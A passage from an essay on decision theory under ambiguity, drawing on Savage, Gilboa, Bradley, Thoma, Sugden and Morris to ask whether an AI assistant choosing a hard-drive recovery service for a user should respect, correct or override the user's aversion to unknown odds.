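Gilboa and colleagues think there may be no perfectly rational choice here. The official could follow a default, as doctors do when they keep to common practice unless they have a good reason to depart from it, but that means accepting a bias towards the status quo. A cautious rule such as maxmin avoids that bias but violates the sure-thing principle. The authors compare the official's position to a moral dilemma. You may feel that you should give money to a beggar and that equally poor people should get equal help, but you cannot do both. People live with such compromises in morality, and the authors think people should expect them in rationality too.

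They would give up one of two axioms, depending on the case. Completeness requires a person to rank every pair of options. They would drop it for bets on cydophines, because a person can decline to bet. When a decision is unavoidable, they would keep completeness and, "with a heavy sigh", relax the sure-thing principle. *Rationality of Belief* explains why they expect so little from completeness. It requires people to rank the options without helping them do so, whereas Savage's other main axioms help people work out what they prefer. For example, someone with reasons to prefer f to g and g to h can combine them into a reason to prefer f to h.

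This is also a reply to Soares, who argued that people should use a single number because they have to choose. Having to choose gives the hard-drive user no better grounds for 0.55 than they had before.

### Savage's small worlds

Savage restricted his theory to what he called small worlds, and thought it "preposterous" and "utterly ridiculous" to use it outside them (Binmore 2017, *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*). In a small world, people can think through everything they might learn before they have to act.

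Binmore describes how someone in a small world would arrive at a prior. She asks what probabilities her gut feelings would suggest after each possible course of events. The answers will probably be inconsistent, so she adjusts them, trusting some hunches more than others, until they fit together. The result is a single prior that sums up the thinking she has already done. She can never finish this process in a large world, because something may happen that she had not thought of. Binmore compares economists who apply Savage's theory to every decision with people who apply Euclid's geometry to the whole globe. Euclid's geometry works in a field, but the angles of a triangle that covers a continent add up to more than 180 degrees.

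The choice between the two recovery services has only a few possible outcomes, but the evidence about B is messy. The user may not have asked whether B's satisfied customers had simpler faults, or whether the technicians who helped them still work there. Someone who has not done the work Alice did has only a guess of 0.55, not a prior in Savage's sense.

### Objective and subjective rationality

Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2010), in *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*, turn the conflict between justification and the need to decide into a formal theory. They give each person two rankings of the options. A choice is objectively rational if the person can convince others that it is right. It is subjectively rational if others cannot convince the person that it is wrong. With C again standing for the set of priors, f is objectively at least as good as g if

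Σ P(s) · u(f(s)) ≥ Σ P(s) · u(g(s)) for every P in C

The subjective ranking is maxmin, so it ranks f at least as high as g if V(f) ≥ V(g), where V(f) is the lowest expected utility of f across the priors in C.

The objective ranking satisfies the full independence axiom but leaves many pairs of options unranked. The subjective ranking covers every pair, but it satisfies only the weaker form of the axiom.

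B's value may be above or below A's 50, so the objective ranking places neither service above the other. The subjective ranking places A higher because B's worst case is 35. The table shows how the rankings change with the range of success rates the user thinks possible for B.

| Possible success rates for B | Objectively better | Subjectively better |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35 to 0.75 | Neither | A |
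| 0.45 to 0.65 | Neither | A |
| 0.52 to 0.75 | B | B |

To convince the user that A is a mistake, a critic would have to show that B's success rate cannot be below 0.50, and a few conflicting reports are not enough evidence for that. The user cannot convince the critic that B is a mistake either, so under this theory A is a reasonable choice but not the only one.

The theory also leaves open which axioms belong in each ranking. Gilboa and colleagues treat this as an empirical question about which arguments people find convincing. If most people gave up their ambiguity aversion once they understood the case against it, the aversion would no longer count as subjectively rational for them.

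### Why the worst case?

Maxmin follows from two conditions that link the objective and subjective rankings. Consistency requires any preference in the objective ranking to appear in the subjective one. Caution applies when one option has known odds, and requires the person to rank an ambiguous option no higher than that one unless the ambiguous option is objectively at least as good. Gilboa and colleagues prove that, given their other axioms, both conditions hold exactly when the subjective ranking is maxmin over the same set of priors as the objective ranking.

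Caution is enough to settle the hard-drive case. B is not objectively at least as good as A, so a user who accepts Caution can take A. But the paper that proposes Caution describes it as a much more demanding assumption than Consistency, and discusses how, without it, the user could apply maxmin to only part of the range. A user who takes seriously only success rates above 0.45 would value B at 45 and choose A, while one who takes seriously only rates above 0.52 would value B at 52 and choose B. If the user's subjective ranking also obeyed the independence axiom in full, the range would shrink to a single prior, and the user would be following Savage again.

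Binmore doubts that a person who has failed to settle on one prior will end up with anything as tidy as a set of them. He proposes instead to average the lowest and highest probabilities of each event. He finds a geometric mean more attractive than an arithmetic one, partly because it has some ambiguity aversion built in. For service B, with equal weights, it gives

√(0.35 × 0.75) ≈ 0.51

This makes B worth about 51, so a user who followed the rule would narrowly choose B. That user would agree with the correcting assistant despite being averse to ambiguity.

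The argument from justification therefore supports some caution when probabilities are hard to defend, but not maxmin in particular. Maxmin also leads to the dynamic inconsistency that Siniscalchi accepts as a consequence of ambiguity aversion.

A critic could add that a user who refuses to make up one number now has to supply two, one for each end of the range. Gilboa and colleagues concede that what counts as hard evidence is ultimately subjective, as is a statistician's choice of significance level. Here the problem is less serious than it looks, because a maxmin user will choose A whether the bottom of the range is 0.35, 0.40 or 0.49. They only need to judge that B might well be worse than A, which is easier to defend than a single estimate of 0.55.

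### A symmetrical urn

This defence is weakest for the experiments that made ambiguity aversion famous. As Binmore says, Ellsberg's urn is about as small as a world can get. The subject knows every possible result of a draw, and there are only two or three.

In the example of the urn with red and black balls, the subject knows nothing that favours either colour, and Gilboa and colleagues admit that 50-50 is the only prior that respects this symmetry. They say the example may mislead people because anyone who wanted to obey Savage's axioms could comfortably adopt that prior.

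They still see something wrong with treating the two urns alike, and explain why with an example of two coins. You have tossed your own coin 1,000 times and got 500 heads. A stranger hands you another coin that you know nothing about. You would probably assign 50 per cent to heads for both, but only the figure for your own coin is based on evidence. A single probability cannot express this difference. But someone can feel the difference and still be willing to bet equally on the two coins. Soares, for example, would expect to revise the estimate for the stranger's coin more readily, but would not pay extra to avoid betting on it.

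Refusing to settle on a single probability is much easier to defend when there is no symmetry to rely on. Gilboa and colleagues accept equal probabilities where a physical mechanism supports them, as with the slots of a roulette wheel, or where they emerge as one divides the possibilities more and more finely. Neither applies to the outbreak of a war. A Martian who knew nothing about Earth would have no good reason to put the chance of war at 50 per cent, and people on Earth know too much about war and peace to treat them as symmetrical. They also can't calculate the probability from past cases, because no two situations are alike. Gilboa and colleagues think most economic decisions are like this.

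The hard-drive user seems to be in it too. The strength of their defence depends on where the 0.55 comes from. If a sound method for combining conflicting reports produced it, it is a justified probability, and the user has no good objection to using it. If it is only the midpoint of the range the user finds believable, another person with the same evidence could reasonably choose 0.48, which would make A the better option.

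An assistant should therefore be careful about learning from games. A user who avoids an urn with unknown contents may also avoid untested medicines, but the argument from justification supports avoiding the medicines much better than it supports avoiding the urn.

### Valuing the chance itself

Another defence does apply to the urn, and it is compatible with people having ordinary probabilities. In *Ellsberg's Paradox and the Value of Chances*, the philosopher Richard Bradley (2015) suggests that people care about the chances they are given as well as the prizes they win. By a chance he means an objective feature of the world that a person may be uncertain about, such as the proportion of red balls in an urn. He thinks chances can have diminishing value, as money does. Going from no chance of a prize to a one-third chance may matter more to someone than going from two-thirds to certainty.

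Bradley reduces Ellsberg's three-colour urn to three balls. One is red, and each of the other two is black or yellow. The urn therefore has three possible contents, and the table shows the chance of winning each bet in each case.

| Bet on | Red and two black | One of each colour | Red and two yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
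| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Suppose a person thinks the three contents equally likely. Red and black then have the same average chance of winning, one third, but the chance of winning on black might be anything from 0 to 2/3. If U(x) is the value of having a chance x of the prize, the person prefers red when

U(1/3) > ⅓ · U(2/3) + ⅓ · U(1/3) + ⅓ · U(0)

This simplifies to the first condition below. The same calculation for the other two bets gives the second condition, which must hold for the person to prefer black-or-yellow.

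2 · U(1/3) > U(0) + U(2/3)

2 · U(2/3) > U(1/3) + U(1)

So each extra third of a chance must be worth less than the one before. Anyone who values chances in this way will show Ellsberg's pattern while assigning a single probability to each event and maximising expected utility. Formally, this is a special case of the smooth model of Klibanoff and colleagues. They attribute the curvature of the function φ to an attitude to ambiguity, whereas Bradley says it measures how much the person values the chances.

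To make this consistent with Savage's axioms, Bradley describes the outcomes more fully, so that winning nothing after having a one-third chance is a different outcome from winning nothing after having no chance. He has to give up the standard theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, in which a 50% chance of a prize is worth half as much as the prize. According to Bradley, we must reject Savage's theory, reject von Neumann and Morgenstern's, or call Ellsberg's pattern irrational.

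Diminishing value alone does not make A the better service. Suppose B's chance of success is equally likely to be 0.35 or 0.75. A user who values chances will choose A only if

U(0.50) − U(0.35) > U(0.75) − U(0.50)

An improvement of 15 percentage points must then be worth more to the user than a further 25. If the value of a chance rose with its square root, A would be worth 0.707 and B about 0.729, so the user would still choose B. Other beliefs that average 0.55 within the same range put less weight on its ends, so the value curve would have to bend even more sharply for the user to choose A.

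### Is it reasonable to care about chances?

On the usual view, a chance matters only because it may lead to something good, and it stops mattering once we know what happened. In *How Valuable are Chances?*, Stefánsson and Bradley (2015) call the second claim Chance Neutrality and argue that rational people can reject it.

In one of Stefánsson and Bradley's examples, Bob's father wants to give a spare watch to Bob's sibling. Bob does not particularly want the watch, but he is outraged. He is satisfied when his father tosses a coin for it instead. In another example, a mountaineer called Ann sees little worth in a climb unless it carries some danger, although she does not want to be hurt. They argue that excitement does not fully explain her attitude, because she would think much less of a simulated climb that was just as exciting.

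They also offer a more general argument. Suppose that recovering the drive is worth 100 and losing the files 0, and that the user knows the chance of recovery, x. Its value is

U(x) = x · V(recovery after having chance x) + (1 − x) · V(loss after having chance x)

If Chance Neutrality holds, the words "after having chance x" make no difference, and U(x) is a straight line, 100x. But Stefánsson and Bradley deny that rationality requires the general version of this rule, which makes the value of any lottery the average of the values of its prizes, weighted by their chances. They rely on a theorem by the economist Matthew Rabin. Suppose someone would refuse a 50-50 bet to lose 100 dollars or gain 110, however rich they were. Under the general rule, they must also refuse every 50-50 bet that could lose 1,000 dollars, even if the prize is infinite. Since the first refusal seems reasonable and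 the second seems absurd, Stefánsson and Bradley reject the general rule and Chance Neutrality with it.

This argument is incomplete, because someone can reject the straight-line rule without accepting ambiguity aversion. Lara Buchak, a philosopher whom Stefánsson and Bradley discuss, rejects the rule, but her theory of rational choice is inconsistent with Ellsberg's pattern. The stories of Ann and Bob do not complete the argument, because Bob wants fair treatment and Ann wants a challenge, while someone with a broken hard drive usually just wants the files back.

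U can bend only if the value of recovering or losing the files depends on the chance the user had of recovering them. So the assistant could ask whether losing the files would be less bad after a 50 per cent chance of saving them than after a 35 per cent chance. Some users might say yes, because they would feel that they had given the files a fair try. A user who said that the odds made no difference to how good or bad either outcome was would have no reason of this kind to choose A.

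If outcomes can include whatever a person claims to care about, this defence could seem to excuse any choice, because someone who breaks an axiom can always redescribe the outcomes until the violation disappears. Stefánsson and Bradley share this worry, so they add only objective chances to the description. With this restriction, the theory doesn't permit every choice, but the sure-thing principle still rules out much less than before. In Ellsberg's table, the two pairs of bets differ only in what yellow pays. Once the outcomes include chances, the pairs differ in other ways too, so the principle no longer forbids the common pattern.

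Any content the theory has must then come from limits on how people may value chances. Wolfgang Schwarz, another philosopher, favours this general approach of keeping the expected-utility rule and constraining the utilities. Bradley's curve is one such constraint, and experiments can test it. He cites several in which people avoided ambiguity for gains and sought it for losses, though he calls the evidence fairly sparse. People who dislike missing information should dislike it equally in both cases. Bradley thinks the difference fits his account, because people already treat gains and losses of money differently.

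But that result creates a difficulty for an assistant. The hard-drive user could see a recovered drive as a gain or an unrecovered one as a loss. If their attitude to chances changes with the description, the assistant has to decide which description to use.

### What an assistant would learn to respect

If either defence succeeds for a particular user, the assistant should treat the aversion as part of what that user wants. It should choose A for someone who judges options by maxmin or who values chances on a steep enough curve, but it should first look for better evidence about B. If an audit showed that B's success rate was between 0.52 and 0.60, B would be better under every prior, and both kinds of user should accept it.

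The two defences imply different choices when the evidence about B is good but B's chance of success is still uncertain. Suppose reliable records show that half of firms like B recover 35 per cent of drives and the other half recover 75 per cent, but the user cannot tell which kind B is. The records now justify the figure of 0.55. A user who chose A only because they could not justify a probability should therefore switch to B. A user with a steep enough curve should stay with A, because B's chance of recovering the drive may still be only 0.35.

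An assistant that had learned only that the user avoids new firms would have no basis for choosing between these actions. It would have to learn why, and it could not safely assume that the same reason applies to other kinds of decisions. Bradley expects people to value chances of money, health and education differently, so a user's caution with investments is weak evidence of how cautious they would want the assistant to be with their files.

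## The case for deferring to the user even if the attitude is irrational

Suppose Savage's followers are right, and the user with the damaged hard drive is making a mistake by preferring service A. The drive still belongs to the user, who could have taken it to A without justifying the decision to anyone. Even if the assistant would choose better, it may not have the authority to overrule the user.

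People face the same question when they choose for relatives, patients or clients. *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022), by the philosopher Johanna Thoma, illustrates it with two treatments for a life-threatening illness. The first is certain to shorten the patient's life by 2 years. The second has a 10 per cent chance of shortening it by 18 years and otherwise doesn't shorten it at all. The patient values every year equally. The average loss from the second treatment is 0.1 × 18 = 1.8 years, so a patient who cared only about the average would take it. But Thoma thinks a patient could also reasonably take the first, to rule out losing 18 years.

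Thoma sees three possible answers to how someone else should choose for this patient. Under the permissive answer, the chooser may apply any reasonable attitude to risk, including their own. Under the required answer, everyone who chooses for others must apply the same attitude, such as neutrality or the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. Under the deferential answer, the chooser must follow the patient's attitude, or a best guess at it.

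Thoma writes mainly for people who think that more than one attitude to risk is rational. For anyone who thinks that only one is rational, the permissive answer amounts to requiring that attitude, but they must still choose between requiring it and deferring to the patient. Critics of ambiguity aversion face this choice too, because showing that a user's attitude is irrational does not show that an assistant may override it.

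### Why defer?

Philosophers' intuitions about the medical case conflict. Lara Buchak thinks we believe we must defer to a patient's attitude to risk when we know it. Luc Bovens thinks it perfectly reasonable to choose more cautiously for other people than they would for themselves, even if their own choices would be rational and fully informed. He points out that the chooser has to answer for the result, and may not want a disaster to happen "on my watch". Thoma replies that if choosers may pick the attitude to risk, it is unclear why they may pick only a more cautious one.

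People's actual behavior does not resolve the disagreement. The meta-analysis *Decision making for others involving risk* (Polman and Wu, 2020) found that people's predictions of what others would choose had little relation to what they chose for them. Another, *Do our risk preferences change when we make decisions for others?* (Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney, 2019), combined 78 results from 49 studies with 7,576 participants. It found no overall difference in risk-taking between choices for oneself and choices for others, although the type of decision and its framing mattered. Thoma notes that unless the permissive answer is right, people regularly fail in their duties to others. But they may well do so, especially if they rarely ask what the other person wants.

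There are two main arguments for deference. One is that a person's attitude to risk helps determine which gambles are in their interest, which would make the first treatment better for a cautious patient. The other is that respecting people's autonomy includes respecting how they make decisions about their own lives. If ambiguity aversion is a mistake, the first argument is much weaker, but the second does not depend on the user being right. Some defenders of the second argument make an exception for choices that clearly go against a person's interests, but giving up an estimated 5 points out of 100 does not seem to be such a choice.

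Thoma herself thinks the answer depends on the kind of attitude the person has. Suppose the chooser gives a cautious patient the second treatment, and the patient is lucky and loses no years. A patient who cares about the chances themselves, as in Bradley's account of Ellsberg's choices, has still lost something they valued, while a patient who was cautious only in order to live longer has everything they wanted.

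She compares a mere strategy to a shopper's habit of taking the left-hand one of two identical lettuces. Handing the shopper the other lettuce doesn't wrong them. Attitudes to risk may matter more, because they can be part of someone's character. Even so, a cautious person might be happy to have a more daring agent. The same could be true of the hard-drive user, who may have turned to an assistant partly to avoid their own planning errors.

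An assistant should therefore treat instructions and habits differently. If the user says "only use firms with a long record", they have used their authority to decide, and the assistant should book A or ask them to reconsider. But if the assistant has only noticed that the user tends to avoid new firms, the user has not yet decided how it should choose for them.

### What changes when the odds are unknown

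Thoma assumes that the chooser and the patient know the probabilities and agree on them. In her example, the cautious patient loses exactly 0.2 years on average if the chooser defers. In the hard-drive case, deferring lowers the user's chance of success by 5 points on the best estimate, but the true effect could be anything from a loss of 25 points (if B's success rate is 0.75) to a gain of 15 (if it is 0.35). An assistant that corrects the user cannot promise that B gives them a better chance than A, which makes it harder to justify overriding them for their own good.

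Unknown odds also make it less clear what the assistant should defer to. With known odds, it can take the probabilities from the evidence and the attitude from the user. With unknown odds, the user brings both an attitude and a set of priors, and choices may not separate them. The user who values B at 45, for example, may have an α of 0.75 or of 1, depending on their range. Suppose the assistant then finds more reports, which narrow the range to between 0.48 and 0.72. With an α of 0.75, B is now worth

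0.75 × 48 + 0.25 × 72 = 54

and the user should switch to B. With an α of 1, B is worth 48 and the user should stay with A. An assistant that wants to keep the user's attitude while updating the evidence has to know which description is right.

If the assistant knows nothing about the user's attitude, it needs a default. Buchak proposes that people who choose for a stranger should use the most cautious of the reasonable attitudes to risk, because no reasonable person could blame them for being too careful. The philosopher Orri Stefánsson extends this principle to ambiguity aversion, which would make A the default. Thoma objects that Buchak does not explain why people can be blamed for too much daring but not for too much caution. A user who doesn't mind ambiguity and loses their files at A could fairly ask why the assistant passed over a service with a better estimated chance of keeping them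 safe.

### Correcting choices by formula

Economists have a method for correcting people's choices, called "debiasing", which an AI assistant could easily copy. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes how Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker proposed it in 2001 for cases such as a doctor choosing a treatment for an unconscious patient. The patient once answered a survey about hypothetical treatments, but no expected-utility model fits all the answers. The doctor's advisers instead fit a prospect-theory model, which combines a utility function with extra weight on losses and a distortion of probabilities. They then remove the extra weight and the distortion, keep the utility function, and choose the treatment with the highest expected utility.

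The equivalent for ambiguity would be to fit alpha-maxmin to the user's past choices, keep the utilities and the range, and set α to one half. If the fitted α is 0.75, this raises the value of B from 45 to 55, and the assistant picks B. Setting α to one half would remove the extra weight on the bad end of the range, but choosing by midpoints can still violate Savage's axioms.

In *Merely Means Paternalist?* (2023), Thoma argues against debiasing even on assumptions that favour it. She grants that expected utility is the right theory of rational choice, that prospect theory describes people accurately, and that helping people pursue their own goals more effectively can be acceptable.

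Her first argument is that the fitted utility function may leave out some of those goals. Two people might make the same choices about money, so that the same model fits both, even though one sees bets only as a way to get money and the other also cares about the probability of avoiding any loss. Debiasing might help the first person, but it leaves out something the second values, and their choices do not show which person is which. Setting α to one half carries the same risk. It may help a user who wants only the files and worries too much about B's worst case. But if the user also objects to relying on an untested firm, the assistant would be removing that objection without checking whether it was a mistake.

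Thoma's second argument uses the example of the Cookie Monster, who values every cookie equally. Offered 47 cookies for certain or an even chance of 100 or none, he takes the 47. He would switch to the gamble only if the certain offer fell below 45. His cousin, the Cookie Aficionado, values cookies the same way but takes the gamble because it yields 50 on average. Thoma thinks neither is irrational. Both can satisfy the axioms of expected utility if the Monster's utility function can reflect his caution as well as his liking for cookies.

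An adviser who makes the Monster choose like his cousin only replaces one acceptable way of pursuing cookies with another. Debiasing does this to everybody, because it treats all extra weight on losses and all distortion of probabilities as error. Thoma doubts that people who differ so much in their attitudes to risk would all be neutral once they stopped making mistakes. If an adviser must make someone's choices consistent, Thoma would use the expected-utility model that best fits those choices, to change them as little as possible.

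Setting α to one half also assumes that everyone would be neutral if they reasoned well. This second argument needs some changes before it applies to ambiguity, because Savage's theory permits many attitudes to risk but only one to ambiguity. A defender of correction can therefore say that rationality requires neutrality. But the theory lets the user choose the probability. A user who values B at 45 could satisfy Savage by giving B a 0.45 chance of success, and would still choose A. Under Thoma's rule of changing as little as possible, an assistant that corrected this user might have to book A, just as a deferring assistant would.

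That result depends on which choices the model has to fit. The same user would value a side bet on B's failure at 35, as if B's chance of success were 0.65. The single probability that fits both bets equally well is 0.55, halfway between 0.45 and 0.65, and with that probability the assistant chooses B again. People with broken hard drives rarely bet on failure, which is some reason to fit only the bets on success. But the user's best estimate is 0.55, so an assistant that acted on 0.45 would be attributing to the user a belief they do not hold.

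### Is there a rational person inside?

Infante and colleagues make a more basic objection, which is that debiasing depends on a model of people as inner rational agents with consistent preferences, inside a psychological shell that distorts those preferences. If there is no such agent, they argue, there may be no true preferences for an adviser to recover.

One example is an experiment in which students who already owned a coffee mug asked a median of $7.12 to give it up, while students who could choose between a mug and money valued the mug at $3.12. Owning a mug for a few minutes seems a poor reason to value it twice as highly. But we can't tell from this whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

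Ellsberg's three-colour urn raises the same difficulty. Someone with the common pattern of choices could become consistent by reversing either of their two preferences. Setting α to one half would also work, making them indifferent within both pairs of bets if they think every mix of black and yellow balls is possible. The symmetry between black and yellow supports that solution, but the hard-drive case has no such symmetry.

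To test the idea of an inner agent, Infante and colleagues imagine SuperReasoner, who has Einstein's intelligence, Gandhi's self-control and a memory of every published fact. He is otherwise like Joe, an ordinary man who is more likely to take cream cake in a cafeteria if it is prominently displayed. They ask whether the cake's position would still affect SuperReasoner. It might, since none of his extra abilities would enable him to work out how much he should want cake.

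A SuperReasoner with the hard-drive user's tastes would have read every report on B, would make no arithmetic errors, and would see that his choices violated the sure-thing principle. Whether he would then give up his preference for A depends on whether he cared about the violation. Savage cared about such violations, but that doesn't show that every good reasoner would.

Sugden (2022), in *Debiasing or regularisation?*, points out that expected utility theory has no concept of a true preference. It requires only that a set of preferences be consistent, and many different sets are. It has no concept of bias either, because a bias is a departure from something correct. Sugden still sees a use for the economists' formula. A health official who divides a budget among patients owes the public consistent reasons, and may need to adjust inconsistent survey answers to provide those reasons. But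 the official should present the adjustments as their own judgement about how to decide, not as a discovery of what each patient really prefers.

Private individuals don't owe anyone this consistency. Sugden thinks they are entitled to take one choice at a time and act on whatever seems important. An assistant working for one person is therefore less justified than the official in imposing a rule. If its developer sets α to one half anyway, the assistant should tell users that the developer chose this rule.

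Thoma (2021), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, accepts much of this criticism but thinks it goes too far. Thoma presents the problem as a dilemma about what "true preferences" are. If they are supposed to be in people's heads already, then everyone who chooses inconsistently must be acting against their own better judgement, which is implausible. If they are only what people would prefer under ideal conditions, they may have little to do with what people want now. For example, a person who knew everything might not want to read, but that doesn't justify taking books away from someone who wants to read now.

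Her solution, which builds on work by the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel, starts from people's desires for particular features of the options. An adviser may set aside a choice if it rests on a clear misunderstanding of the options and the person would otherwise have chosen differently. For example, a vegetarian with a sweet tooth might avoid mince pies because they wrongly think the pies contain meat. If a person's choices conflict and none is clearly mistaken, the adviser should accept that there is no fact about which option is better for them.

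This allows an assistant to make some corrections. If a user rejects B only because they think unknown odds increase the variance of a single win-or-lose bet, Whelan's calculation shows that they have misunderstood the bet. The assistant could explain the error, or pick B if it was confident the user would have picked B without it. It would have no such reason to override a user who understood the calculation and still preferred A.

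### One assistant, many choices

So far the assistant has been choosing for one user at a time, but a developer who sets its attitude to ambiguity sets it for every user. Thoma's *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* uses the term "moral proxy problem" for the question of whom such a system acts for. The system may act for "low-level" agents, such as individual users, or "high-level" agents, such as developers and regulators, who control many of its choices at once.

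In one of Thoma's examples, a rescue centre can send its team to an accident where it will certainly save one person, or to another where it has a 50 per cent chance of saving three people and will otherwise save nobody. Thoma thinks a human coordinator could reasonably choose the certain rescue. But suppose a designer must settle 100 such independent cases in the same way. Always choosing the certain rescue saves 100 people. Always taking the gamble saves 150 on average and has a chance below 0.5 per cent of saving fewer than 100, so the choice that seemed reasonable in one case would almost certainly save fewer people as a policy.

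In her other example, a self-driving car can stay in its lane, with a 0.3 per cent chance of killing one person, or change lanes, with a 0.1 per cent chance of killing two. Many drivers might stay in lane to avoid any chance of two deaths. Over 100,000 independent cases, that policy causes 300 deaths on average, compared with 200 for changing lanes.

Thoma assumes precise probabilities, but when the odds are unknown, the argument depends heavily on what the cases have in common. The table compares three ways of serving 1,000 users with broken hard drives. The last column gives the range that the number of recovered drives would fall within about 95 per cent of the time, given the success rates described.

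| Where the assistant sends 1,000 users | Average number of drives recovered | Likely range |
|---|---|---|
| Service A | 500 | 469 to 531 |
| 1,000 different services like B, with unrelated success rates that average 0.55 | 550 | 519 to 581 |
| One service B, whose rate is equally likely to be 0.35 or 0.75 | 550 | 320 to 380, or 723 to 777 |

When the services are independent, about 50 more users lose their files under the cautious policy, and the risk of recovering fewer than 500 drives is below one in a thousand. When everyone goes to the same service, the unknown rate does not average out, just as it didn't for the firm with ten damaged drives, and there is an even chance that about 150 more people lose their files than would have at A.

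Some ambiguity-averse people would remain unpersuaded even if the services were independent. The figures in the second row depend on the success rates averaging 0.55. A maxmin chooser who thinks that all 1,000 rates could be as low as 0.35 would expect only 350 successes in the worst case, and would still prefer A. Making many bets reduces the risk from bad luck but not the risk that every estimate is too high. Before relying on the second row, a developer would need to check how accurate the assistant's earlier estimates had been.

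High-level agents do have one advantage when many users share the same unknown, because they can learn from the first few cases. Suppose the assistant sends 40 users to B and then sends everyone else to whichever service looks better. Forty cases would nearly always show whether B's rate was 0.35 or 0.75, since the expected number of successes is 14 at the lower rate and 30 at the higher one. The policy would recover about 494 drives if B is bad and 750 if it is good, or 622 on average. But the first 40 users still face unknown odds, and only later users benefit from the results. An ambiguity-averse user among the 40 could reasonably complain that the assistant was acting for someone else.

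Thoma thinks either solution to the moral proxy problem has a serious drawback. If systems act for individual users, designers must knowingly accept worse results overall. If systems act for designers or regulators, companies and governments gain control over choices that people used to make for themselves, and users may have to live with decisions they would never have made. The aggregate gain does not compensate a cautious user, because they take only one drive and their odds are the same however many other people use the assistant.

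The conflict is smaller when one user delegates many small choices, because the same person receives the combined result and may have reason to judge the choices together. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) describes a client who is cautious about each investment and also about having enough money in retirement. Avoiding shares every time could leave the client poor in old age, so an adviser cannot defer to both kinds of caution.

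### Representative or tool

Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest that how far an assistant should defer depends on its job. In their proxy model, the assistant represents its user, as a lawyer or personal assistant does, and should take risks as the user would. In their off-the-shelf model, the assistant is a tool for producing good results, and its developers set its attitude to risk or limit the range of attitudes it can take.

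An assistant that writes emails and arranges meetings in the user's name is a proxy. If it is much bolder than the user, other people will get a false impression of the user. Clatterbuck and colleagues do not count travel agents as proxies, and an assistant that picks a data-recovery service seems more like a travel agent. Nobody will judge the user's character by the choice of B. That supports treating the assistant as a tool here, although the same assistant may have acted as a proxy an hour earlier, when it wrote to the user's employer.

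Users can keep some control over a tool by choosing among versions of it. Clatterbuck and colleagues compare this to choosing a retirement fund. In a table they reproduce from the broker Charles Schwab, a conservative portfolio returned 8.1 per cent a year between 1970 and 2014, with a maximum loss of 14 per cent, while an aggressive one returned 10 per cent, with a maximum loss of 44.4 per cent. Savers can pick the one that suits them without managing the investments themselves. Developers could also let each assistant adapt to its user, within limits that prevent a reckless user from making it reckless.

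Clatterbuck and colleagues mention ambiguity aversion but focus on people who want to avoid the worst outcomes of bets with known odds. Their menu could also work for ambiguity. A developer might offer one setting that uses only established services and another that goes by the best estimate, and publish how often each recovers people's files. If the second had recovered 55 per cent of drives in many similar cases, a user would have good evidence about that setting's odds, even though service B's own odds were still unknown. Many ambiguity-averse users could then choose it without changing their attitude. A user who cared about B's odds in particular might still prefer A.

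## The case that the aversion is caution towards people who know more

Service B has owners, who probably know how often it recovers drives. The arguments so far have left this out by treating B much like an urn. If the owners also want the user's money, the user has an ordinary reason to be careful. On a fourth view, ambiguity aversion is mainly a rule of thumb that protects people from others who know more than they do, or from blame for a choice that turns out badly. People misapply it when nobody knows more than they do and nobody is judging them. An assistant should therefore learn when the rule is useful to the user, and follow it only then.

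### What a sales pitch reveals

Suppose B's true success rate is either 0.35 or 0.75, with equal chances, so the average is 0.55. A salesperson who knows the rate always recommends B when it is bad, but only half the time when it is good, because word of mouth then brings in plenty of customers. A user who hears the pitch can work out that B's expected success rate has fallen to about 0.48.

1. The chance that B is bad and the user hears a pitch is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. The chance that B is good and the user hears a pitch is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The total chance of a pitch is 0.75.

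2. Given a pitch, the chance that B is bad is 0.5 / 0.75 = 2/3.

3. The chance that B recovers the drive is therefore (2/3 × 0.35) + (1/3 × 0.75) ≈ 0.483.

Service A, at 0.50, now has the higher expected utility. This user has a single probability for B and obeys Savage's axioms. An assistant that "corrected" them by going back to 0.55 would be ignoring evidence.

| What the user knows | Chance that B works | Better service |
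|---|---|---|
| Nobody is selling B | 0.55 | B |
| The salesperson pushes B whatever its rate | 0.55 | B |
| The salesperson always pushes a bad B and pushes a good B half the time, and has pushed it | 0.483 | A |
| The same salesperson has not pushed B | 0.75 | B |

If the salesperson always pushes a bad B, A is better whenever they push a good B less than 60 per cent of the time. Users will rarely know how often a salesperson pushes a good B. Someone who avoids unfamiliar firms that are keen to have their business may do nearly as well as someone who tries to calculate it, with much less effort.

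### Suspicion and Ellsberg's urn

In *Risk, Uncertainty and Hidden Information*, the economist Stephen Morris (1997) argues that supporters of expected utility have always accepted this kind of caution. He quotes a textbook example in which you tell a room full of meteorologists that the probability of rain tomorrow is 0.95, and they all rush to bet against you. It would be wise to reconsider your estimate, since they probably know more about the weather than you do.

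In his own model, two people disagree about whether a Republican will win an election, and each has received a private hint about the result. Each knows that the other will bet only if the other's hint is encouraging, so the other's willingness to bet is a reason for caution. In one version of the model, they will not bet at any price unless one person's initial odds are more than four times the other's. Someone who initially gave the Republican a 60 per cent chance would therefore never bet against someone who gave a 40 per cent chance, although both would have bet at even odds without the hints.

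This doesn't directly explain Ellsberg's results. A subject who can bet on either colour from either urn has no reason to fear an experimenter who knows the mixture, because the offer gives no information about which colour is more common. Morris suggests that people who still avoid the unknown urn are misapplying "a very sensible heuristic". They have learned to distrust offers from people who may know more, and do so even when the offer is harmless.

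### Taking away the experimenter's advantage

In *Is Ambiguity Aversion a Preference?* (2024), the economist Daniel Chen tested a version of this idea by having participants create the unknown odds for each other. The first experiment involved 418 people in 16 sessions in Zurich. Each person chose one of two symbols, such as a heart and a smiley, to send to the others. Each person had a "symbol coin", which landed on whichever symbol most of the other participants had sent. They could bet on that coin or on an ordinary coin toss by the computer, and a win paid 4 euros. Participants put a value on each of the four bets and received the one they valued most.

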